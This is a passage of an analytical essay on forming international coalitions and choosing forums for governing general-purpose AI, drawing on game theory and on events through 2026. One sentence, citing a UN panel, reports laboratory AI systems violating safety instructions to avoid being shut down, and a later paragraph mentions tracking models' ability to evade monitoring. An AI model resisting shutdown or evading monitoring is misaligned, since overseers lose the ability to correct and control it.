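# Building coalitions for the governance of general-purpose AI, and choosing forums for them

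## Why governing general-purpose AI takes a coalition

General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks, such as writing text, generating images, programming or operating a computer, and companies can adapt it and build it into many products. Narrow systems, by contrast, are designed for one use, such as finding eye disease in scans. A few companies in a few countries develop the frontier models, which are the most capable ones at any given time. But people use these models almost everywhere, and some of the harm they make possible can reach people whose governments have no authority over the developers. Rules for the technology therefore usually need a coalition of several governments, and often companies too, that agree to act together on some part of the problem. The members also need a forum in which to discuss and settle terms, which can be a standing body, a summit series, a network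 or a negotiation.

### Who makes the leading models

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose AI model. They run very large amounts of data through layers of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units (the "weights") when the output is wrong. The developer ends up with a set of weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, which matters a good deal for regulation. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, specialised labour and computing power.

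Few organisations can afford that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025, including 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Experts selected the models, so the list is not exhaustive, but hardware is also concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent, and the rest of the world has 10 percent. At several steps of the supply chain, a single company has at least 80 percent of the world market: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing those chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips.

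Industry produced over 90 percent of the models on Stanford's list. Private firms therefore make many of the decisions a regulator would care about, including which safeguards a model has and when the public gets it. Governments often struggle to check those decisions. The United Nations panel found that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. This is one reason a coalition may need companies as members.

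### What one government's rules leave out

Frontier development is so concentrated that the United States could regulate most of it by itself, but it has chosen a light touch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before they release it. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Other governments cannot change that, but they can set conditions for sale in their own markets, as the European Union does in its AI Act, although the EU decided in 2026 to defer the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Such conditions influence companies that want customers in the country but do little about a model that reaches the country some other way.

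Open-weight models are the clearest example of why governance takes a coalition. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model, and can run the model where no one monitors them. A government that restricts an open-weight model at home is still affected by what people abroad do with it.

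Cyberattackers can work from abroad too. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Britain remains vulnerable even though it has its own AI Security Institute. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing.

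Loss of control is a less certain danger, but harder to confine. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel reports that AI systems in the laboratory have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. If one country's developers lost control of such a system, people in other countries would share the danger without having had a say in the precautions.

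Governments can manage some AI risks without a coalition. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, an analysis for the Washington think tank Brookings, expect national governments to deal with a significant part of the known risks, such as bias and invasions of privacy, often under existing law. But they argue that when national rules differ, companies can play one jurisdiction off against another, and governments may compete by lowering their standards.

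### Free-riding and the fear of a rival

Too few governments may adopt common rules even when the rules would leave all of them better off. The usual explanation is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or spending without contributing. For example, a government that lets its developers skip expensive safety tests still gains from the tests that other governments require.

Some invented numbers show why this is hard to stop. Suppose ten states can each require safety tests. A state that requires them loses 4, and its tests reduce risk by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten. If all ten require the tests, each gains 10 and loses 4, which leaves it with 6. If none does, each has 0. A state that drops out while the other nine continue gains 9 and loses nothing, so it does better by leaving. A state that acts alone gains 1 and loses 4. If every government reasons this way,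 each ends up with 0 instead of 6.

Rivalry adds a somewhat different problem. Unlike a free-rider, a government in a race may be willing to hold back if its rival does the same, but it cannot tell whether the rival is doing so, and it fears that its own restraint will give the rival the lead. The United States and China are close enough for this fear to be reasonable. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the top American model a year earlier. Companies face similar pressure, which Bengio and colleagues warn can lead them to put speed ahead of managing risk.

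Free-riding and fear of rivals call for different remedies. A coalition can discourage free-riding if it has something valuable to withhold from outsiders, such as access to a market or to test results. The threat of exclusion will not reassure a government that fears a rival, because that government needs evidence that the rival is keeping its word.

### Declarations, treaties and ways of deciding

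Governments that cooperate can choose how firmly to commit themselves. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without legal obligation. In 2023, for example, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for AI developers. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, binds the states that ratify it.

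Soft law is quicker to agree on than a treaty, and other bodies can borrow it freely. Kerry and colleagues trace one example to 2016, when Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers. The ministers passed the work to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, which turned it into a set of principles in 2019. The G20, which includes China, then based a declaration on those principles. But a government or company that ignores a soft-law principle breaks no law. A treaty requires more of its members, but it gives them legal grounds for complaint when one of them breaks it.

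Forums also differ in how they decide. Under consensus, a text passes only if no member objects. The UN General Assembly adopted its twenty-year review of information-society policy this way in December 2025. Under a voting rule, a majority can adopt a text over objections. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the General Assembly adopted it by a vote within days. Negotiators seeking consensus tend to weaken the text until the least willing government can accept it, but no member can later say that the others overruled it. A vote allows a stronger text, but the states that lose may stay out, and the text will govern little if those are the states where the frontier developers work.

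### Two states, a few, or all of them

Bilateral cooperation involves two states. Minilateral cooperation involves a small number of states that take part because of their relevance or shared views. Multilateral cooperation is open to all or nearly all states, as in the United Nations.

There is a reasonable argument that on some subjects only the United States and China matter at first. Kerry and colleagues hold that no broad consensus on military uses of AI is possible until the two agree. The AI100 project takes a similar view of rules on AI risks in general, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress", 2026). But when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a mechanism for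 notifying incidents, as Mills reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). Other governments also have their own reasons for not leaving the matter to these two. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power, meaning an influential state other than the United States or China, can match their AI capabilities alone, but that such states can together preserve some choice over the technology they use.

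One argument for small groups is that they can act quickly. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* gives the example of I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, whose leaders held their first summit within a year of forming it. Small groups may also cooperate more deeply. Kerry and colleagues expect the closest cooperation on AI among like-minded economic and security allies, because a wider membership has less common ground. They add that the G7 countries have clear jurisdiction over many developers and plenty of expertise. In their account, a core group agrees first and then brings in others. The G7's code of conduct is an example, since 49 governments outside the G7 joined a "friends group" to support it.

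These two accounts differ on what holds a small group together. The World Economic Forum puts shared interests ahead of shared values, so that governments which dislike each other can still cooperate on one problem. Kerry and colleagues rely much more on like-mindedness. A small group could include both the United States and China on the first view, but probably not on the second.

Small groups have weaknesses that their supporters mostly admit. The Forum warns that changes of leadership and quarrels between members can derail them, that voluntary commitments lack enforcement, and that many separate coalitions may produce conflicting agreements. The G7's recent record supports some of these concerns. Tanner and colleagues note that ministers updated the reporting framework for the code of conduct in May 2026, but that the leaders did not mention the process in their statements a month later.

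Universal bodies offer wider consent and reach. The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Their governments have little reason to apply rules they didn't help write, but their cooperation matters if people within their borders can download a dangerous model. In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together.

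Wide membership makes it harder to agree on priorities. In the consultations before that meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups, such as companies and civil society, put safety first. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes governments and companies as still divided over the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. The leading powers also want different things from the UN. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

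Regional organisations fall somewhere in between. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 documents on AI from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific bodies, ASEAN and APEC. They found that all four prioritise the same ten themes but pursue them by different means, and they conclude that rules can work together without being identical. Official documents are useful evidence of what governments say they want but much weaker evidence of whether the rules work, so the study cannot settle whether regional bodies do better than universal ones.

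Much of the disagreement over coalition size seems to depend on where a danger arises. A handful of governments can deal with most of the danger if it lies in how developers train frontier models, but more are needed if it lies in what people do with models that anyone can download.

### The position in December 2026

No binding global agreement covers frontier AI models, though governments and companies have made many declarations. In September 2026, 21 countries, not including the United States or China, called for stronger oversight of frontier AI (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft endorsed ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). There are also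 rival groupings. By the summer, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains with a nonbinding declaration, and 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

Anyone who wants to negotiate an agreement first has to find out which states or companies the issue requires, and how many of them must start before others gain by joining. The next step is to decide whom to approach first and what to offer them. After that come the choice of forum, which depends on who has to take part, and the timetable, which will be shorter for security incidents than for technical standards. Once there is an agreement, its members need a way to check that the others are keeping their promises.

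## Working out whose participation an issue requires

The states an agreement needs depend on the problem it has to solve. A common test format can work well among whoever adopts it, but a promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models may achieve little if one country with a capable developer stays out. Organisers therefore need to analyse the problem before they recruit anyone. They can ask whether a member would gain by breaking the agreement, and how the members' separate efforts combine into a result.

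### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

In a coordination problem, all parties want a common rule, and none gains by breaking it once the rest follow it. Driving on the same side of the road is the standard example. In a cooperation problem, all parties are better off if everyone keeps the rule, but each does better still by breaking it while the others comply. The ten states deciding whether to require safety tests faced a cooperation problem.

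A coordination problem has different payoffs. Suppose two governments each choose between two methods, X and Y, for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. If both choose X, government A gains 3 and government B gains 2. If both choose Y, A gains 2 and B gains 3. If they choose differently, nobody can compare the results and both gain 0. Once both use X, B may still wish they had chosen Y, but it would lose 2 by switching alone, so nobody has to check that it keeps using X.

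The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, applied this distinction to agreements between states, though he calls cooperation "collaboration". He holds that conventions are enough for coordination because it is self-enforcing, while collaboration requires ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. By "self-enforcing" he means that defecting immediately harms the defector and that the harm comes from the defection itself, so an arrangement that lasts only because each state expects the others to retaliate doesn't qualify. Stein adds that states which all want to avoid a bad outcome may still disagree about which common rule to adopt, as A and B do. Negotiations over a standard can therefore be long and bitter even though the standard is easy to maintain afterwards.

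Stein also describes a mixed case, which may fit the rivalry over AI better than either pure type. Some parties would break the rule whatever the others did, while the rest would keep it if they were sure that everyone else would. He expects an agreement between them to be lopsided, with restrictions on the first group and assurances for the second. This is hard to apply to the United States and China, because a government determined to stay ahead has good reason to claim that it only fears its rival.

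The diagnosis also affects how wide the membership should be. *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (Martin, 1992) derives the hypothesis that multilateral organisation can be a feasible and efficient answer to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game-theoretic models to reach the compatible view that states coordinate relatively easily but struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements to cooperate. If they are right, a universal forum is a sensible place to settle a shared vocabulary for AI incidents but a poor place to settle a limit on training that some members hope to evade. Neither paper is about AI, though, and an AI issue can shift between a coordination problem and a collaboration problem during a negotiation.

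### Sum, minimum and maximum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1983 that the amount of a shared good sometimes depends on the smallest contribution, not the total. He imagined an island where each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are.

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global public goods, meaning benefits that no country can be kept from enjoying, partly by whose effort they depend on. Some depend on total effort (the sum), as the climate does on everyone's emissions. Others, such as smallpox eradication, depend on the weakest link (the minimum), because the disease could return to any country as long as it survived in one. A third group, which includes asteroid deflection, depends on the single best effort (the maximum), because one successful mission protects everybody.

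Suppose that states A, B, C, D and E put 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 units of effort into some shared protection. How much protection they get depends heavily on the rule for combining their efforts.

| What the five states do | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts stay at 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| A adds 2 units | 27 | 1 | 11 |
| E adds 2 units | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| A stops | 16 | 0 | 7 |
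| E stops | 24 | 0 | 9 |

Under the sum rule, an organiser should approach A and B first, and can do without E. Under the minimum rule, E is as necessary as A. Most of A's effort is wasted, and A would do better to use 2 units of it to help E, which would triple everyone's protection. Further help to E alone would add no protection, because D is also at 3. Under the maximum rule, A can supply the protection by itself, so it needs partners only to share the cost or to give their consent.

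The rules also create different incentives. A state that cuts its effort under the sum rule loses only a small part of the benefit, so free-riding is attractive. Under the minimum rule, a state that drops below the rest immediately reduces its own protection, so it has less reason to cheat if it values that protection. A state that falls short under this rule may be poor or indifferent, in which case money or training will probably work better than threats.

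Barrett devotes a separate chapter to mutual restraint, or agreement on what states ought not to do. Restraint can combine the worst features of both types, because a single violation may undo everyone else's caution while benefiting the violator. Several disputes over AI concern this kind of restraint.

The right membership may also depend on which state leads. In a model of repeated contributions to a public good, Stone and his co-authors find that a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition whose members contribute less. An initiative led by the United States might therefore need different partners from one led by the United Kingdom on the same issue. The number of partners needed before others will join has to be worked out separately.

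### Which states the main AI issues need

Agreeing on common test methods looks most like a coordination problem. Developers would rather run one set of tests than a different set for every market, and governments can compare results only if the methods match. No state is strictly indispensable, but a method that neither American nor Chinese developers used would miss most frontier models. States with skilled testers matter too, because their expertise is needed to design the tests.

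Whether governments need identical methods is disputed. On algorithmic bias, Turobov and colleagues found that APEC uses regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products and rules) while the African Union has committed itself to datasets that reflect African cultures, and they argue that such different means can produce similar results. This is plausible for bias but less convincing for a question such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, where governments need comparable scores. The type of problem also changes if a bad score leads to restrictions, because developers and the governments that back them then gain from an easier test.

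Incident reporting mostly follows the sum rule, since each report adds to what everyone knows about how AI systems fail. The home states of frontier developers matter most because those developers see failures that nobody else does, although hospitals and banks in other countries will notice some that the developers miss. Free-riding is likely because reporting can damage the reporter's reputation while everyone benefits from the lesson. An urgent warning about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting comes closer to the maximum rule, because one good report is enough and a small group with strong detection could supply it.

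Whose participation is needed to prevent dangerous misuse depends on how people get access to the model. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse and cut off users, and an agreement mainly needs the developer's home government. Open-weight models are closer to the minimum rule, because one release can undo the restraint of every other developer. An agreement to withhold certain weights therefore needs every state with a developer capable of producing them. That means the United States and China first, but the list will grow as training becomes cheaper.

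It is debatable whether the minimum rule fits misuse. People who expect defences to keep up can treat misuse as a sum problem, since every government that repairs its software or screens orders for dangerous DNA removes some of the risk, so a partial coalition still helps. People who fear that one engineered pathogen would be enough to cause a catastrophe will see little value in a partial coalition. Coalition theory can't settle this disagreement, because it is about biology and computer security.

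Restraint to prevent loss of control follows the minimum rule more clearly. If an uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build one. A binding limit therefore needs both the United States and China. Britain has some claim to a place because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A declaration can start with fewer countries, and whether Britain's proposed Manchester Compact on human control needs both powers is for its campaign to decide.

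Research on how to control AI is different, because if one laboratory finds a reliable method and publishes it, all the others can use it. The result depends on the best effort (the maximum rule), so a state with good researchers can contribute without anyone's permission. But if the method makes models slower or more expensive, developers who would rather not use it still need to adopt it, and the result again depends on the weakest effort (the minimum rule).

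Access to computing power is not a public good in the usual sense, because suppliers can refuse customers and a chip running one country's model is unavailable for another's. A coalition to widen access can begin with any state that has spare capacity, and each further donor adds to the total, but a coalition to restrict access needs every supplier of at least one production step that buyers can't replace. For advanced chips, one state could be enough, whether the Netherlands for the machines that print them, Taiwan for manufacturing or the United States for design, which is why alliances over chip supply focus so much on these states.

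### What states without leading developers can offer

Most states have no frontier developer, but some control things that developers need. Market access is the most familiar example. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and to foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU deferred the act's rules for high-risk systems, which are a separate category from general-purpose models.

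The act, then, legally binds American and Chinese firms that sell in Europe as firmly as European ones. But a firm can keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a multimodal version of its Llama model. The act also excludes military uses, as well as research and development on a model before it goes on the market. It therefore works well for governing products but less well for preventing loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory long before a model is released.

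Chipmaking equipment affects what developers can build. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) treats ASML's lithography machines as a possible weapon for cutting a country off from advanced chips. Less obvious suppliers also have influence. Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon for China, although China is the largest producer of the raw material.

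Such leverage can weaken once a government uses it. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea then fostered its own producers. A state that threatens to withhold a component may get one concession and then lose the customer. Offering coalition members reliable supply could work for longer, though it puts less pressure on a government that doesn't want to join.

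A government that hosts data centres has some say over their land, electricity and permits, and could make reporting or security checks a condition of all three. This probably gives most hosts little leverage, because companies can often build elsewhere. The operator's home government may also have claims. Liu notes that the US CLOUD Act can apply to data on American-owned servers abroad.

Expertise is easier to share without losing it. A government with a good testing institute, such as Britain's, can offer partners findings they could not produce themselves. Diplomatic position can also help. Turobov and colleagues argue that regional bodies gain influence by convening discussions, and describe ASEAN as working with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that none of the three dominates. But a convenor can more easily bring a reluctant developer's government into a discussion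 than persuade it to change its position.

Because individual levers are weak, Liu proposes pooling them in small coalitions where each member supplies something different. For instance, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies specialise in different parts of the supply chain for the light-based components of advanced AI chips. Liu expects such coalitions to spread leverage evenly enough to deter coercion by a superpower. The idea is still a research framework that Liu's project has yet to test against real coalitions. A coalition would also have to hold together if a superpower offered one member a better deal, which may be particularly difficult when one of the companies is American.

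### Whether companies should be members

Governments depend on developers for much of their information, so some agreements can hardly work without companies. For example, a government can't report an incident it never hears about. Firms may also be able to act when their governments refuse to, which matters while the United States rejects mandatory rules.

The main argument against making AI companies members is that they would help write the rules for their own conduct. Stein observed that a dilemma for some parties is not necessarily a dilemma for everyone else. Firms in a concentrated industry would prefer to collude, while the rest of society would prefer them to compete. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell whether an agreement that frees AI companies from a race they dislike benefits the public, because the race is dangerous, or only protects the companies' profits.

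Governments can limit companies' conflict of interest by requiring them to supply information and letting them comment on drafts, while making the decisions themselves. Letting companies vote on the format of incident reports would do less harm than letting them vote on how capable models may become. Even technical choices need some care, because large firms might favour a test that smaller rivals can't afford.

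### The companies' proposals for common limits

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed a limit of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called in September for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

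Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they argued shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in training in September had hurt its competitive position. Their post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

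Those omissions are serious in a cooperation problem, where a promise protects nobody unless someone checks that it is kept. The same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also says that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power. Critics of agreements between rivals make a similar argument.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve for pretraining loss, which is another way of expressing perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards train it for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

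*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives the figures behind Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

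Kaplan would therefore also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would make a limit harder to game, but each needs a test that competitors trust. In this exchange, choosing a measure is partly a coordination problem, because both companies say they want one, and partly a cooperation problem, because each could gain from a measure that understates its own progress.

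Two companies could not make such a limit effective by themselves, because under the minimum rule it would have to cover every developer near the frontier, including Google and the leading Chinese companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these principles, which include independent testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people in charge.

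### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

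They object to private agreement among the chief rivals, but not to a company slowing down by its own decision or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that companies could adopt individually, which may make it legally safer, but a court could still see an agreement if several rivals adopted "common limits". A shared test method probably carries less legal risk, since companies can measure their models in the same way without promising to hold any of them back.

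Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, Huamani reports. President Trump has also rejected the calls for regulation.

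The US government is almost indispensable to a coalition of American companies, even if it never joins, because it can reduce the legal risk with an exemption or make a private agreement unnecessary by setting the limit itself. Until it does either, the companies can exchange test methods more safely than they can promise one another to stop.

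## How large a core group must be before others join

Once organisers know which states an issue requires, they have to work out how many must agree at the start. The minimum viable coalition is the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating than if nobody cooperated, even if all other states free-ride. The critical mass is the number of members beyond which other states gain by joining. A coalition can be viable but still below critical mass, in which case its organisers need some other way to bring in enough states to reach it.

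### The smallest group worth forming

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) studies either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. It opens with a hockey player who called it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. For cooperation problems, which are one kind of either-or choice, Schelling used k for the smallest number of cooperators who are better off than if nobody had cooperated. Those who don't cooperate do better still, and Schelling expected the cooperators to resent them.

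Suppose there are twenty equal states. A state that restrains its AI developers loses 5.5, but its restraint is worth 1 to every state, including itself. If n states cooperate, each of them gets n minus 5.5 and each outsider gets n. The minimum viable coalition is six, because each member would gain 0.5, whereas each member of a coalition of five would lose 0.5. With six members, the fourteen outsiders would get 6 each without restraining their own developers.

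In this example k stays at six however many outsiders there are, but in other cases it can depend on their number. Schelling compared shipowners who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to limit their catch. Enough shipowners have to share the cost of the lighthouse, but they don't lose anything when others use the light. Whalers who limit their catch may gain nothing, however many of them there are, if enough other ships hunt freely. A shared testing institute is like the lighthouse, while a promise to withhold dangerous open-weight models is closer to whaling, because its value depends on how many capable developers remain outside.

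The temptation to stay out of a group can change as the group grows. When subscribers share the cost of a lighthouse, each new one makes joining cheaper for the next. But whalers who limit their catch leave more whales for those who don't, so staying out becomes more tempting as more whalers join. AI developers could face the whalers' problem, since a company that releases its models while its rivals wait gets more of the customers.

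### Why the seventh state stays out

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many states would sign a treaty if nobody could force them to. In his model, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose together what to do, and the outsiders choose separately. He assumes that members keep their promises, which leaves participation as the only problem. The number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit that each cooperator gives a member. In the twenty-state example, the cost is 5.5 and the benefit is 1, so six states sign.

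If one of the six left, the other five would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A seventh state would get only 1.5 by joining but gets 6 by staying out, because the six will carry on without it. The group is therefore stable, since no state gains by leaving or joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a more gradual version of this mechanism, in which members increase their efforts when a state joins and reduce them when one leaves.

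States that deal with one another year after year can threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats, but Barrett argues that this can sustain a larger group only if the others would want to carry out the threat when the time came. If all twenty states cooperate, each gets 14.5. In the punishment he considers, a state that cheats has to make amends by cooperating alone for a while as the others do nothing, which gives each of the others 1. They would do far better to forgive the cheat and go back to 14.5, and the cheat knows this, so the threat wouldn't deter it. In a group of six, the punishers would also get 1 each, but forgiveness would give them only 0.5, so they would punish.

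Similar reasoning leads to Barrett's most discouraging result: stable coalitions tend to be small when the gains from cooperation are large. If cooperating costs 5.5, the twenty states could gain 290 together, but only six sign. If it costs 19.5, all twenty sign, but they gain only 10 in total. When cooperation is barely worthwhile, a single departure ruins it, so every state knows that its own decision matters. When the gains are large, the others will continue even if one state stays out, so each would prefer to be that state. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

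The model is severely simplified. It treats all states as equal, and Barrett admits he has little to say about agreements that fall somewhat short of full cooperation. A laboratory experiment designed to match his assumptions gave very limited support to two of his central predictions, including that the number of cooperators does not depend on the size of the group. The model is probably more reliable for explaining why the next state stays out than for predicting how many will sign.

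The seventh state might still cooperate if it didn't have to act alone. Schelling considered the case where outsiders form their own coalition. If six more states sign a second agreement, each gets 6.5 instead of 6. If another six then sign a third, each member of that group goes from 12 to 12.5. Three small agreements could therefore include eighteen states, compared with six under a single agreement. This is an argument for recruiting a regional body such as ASEAN as a bloc, provided it can commit its members.

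Schelling also noticed that a first coalition can be too large for a second to follow. If fifteen states have already committed, the remaining five get 15 each by staying out and only 14.5 each if they all join. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model of climate negotiations in which dividing the UN's members into smaller groups brought no benefit, although limiting talks to the twenty or so largest emitters did.

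### Penalties, payments and the tipping point

Staying out becomes less attractive if members can penalize outsiders. Suppose each member imposes a loss of 0.5 on each outsider, for instance by restricting trade, without any loss to itself. With n members, an outsider now gets 0.5n. If it joins, it becomes one of n + 1 members and gets n − 4.5.

| States already in | Outsider's payoff without penalties | Outsider's payoff with penalties | Payoff to the next state if it joins |
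|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 19 | 19 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

A seventh state still stays out, because 3 is more than 1.5, but the gap narrows with every new member. At nine members the next state is indifferent, and from ten onwards it does better by joining, so ten is the critical mass. The remaining states should then join one after another until all twenty are in.

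Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that penalties of this kind can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination problem, even though the issue is still a cooperation problem. In the example, membership can settle at six or twenty states, depending on what each expects the others to do.

The core can also pay states to join. It could offer the seventh state 1.5, the eighth 1 and the ninth 0.5, matching what each would otherwise lose by joining. These payments total 3, or 0.5 for each of the six founders. The founders can afford this because each gets 3.5 before payments in a group of nine, compared with 0.5 in a group of six. The tenth state would then need only a token payment to join.

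The founders may not stay. In a group of nine, a founder gets 3.5 as a member, before paying anyone, but would get 4 if it left. The founders therefore have to bind themselves to stay until the group has grown past ten.

Payments work much less well without penalties. Every newcomer would then need a payment of 4.5, no matter how many states had already joined, and any founder would do better by letting the others pay. Barrett concludes more generally that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain.

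A members-only benefit works much like a penalty. Suppose each member gives every other member something worth 0.5, such as early warnings about security flaws, and loses nothing by sharing it. Outsiders still gain from joining only once there are ten members, but a core of five is now enough to start because the members benefit from one another. An AI coalition with useful information to share may therefore be easier to start than one that can only threaten penalties.

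### Making each signature decisive

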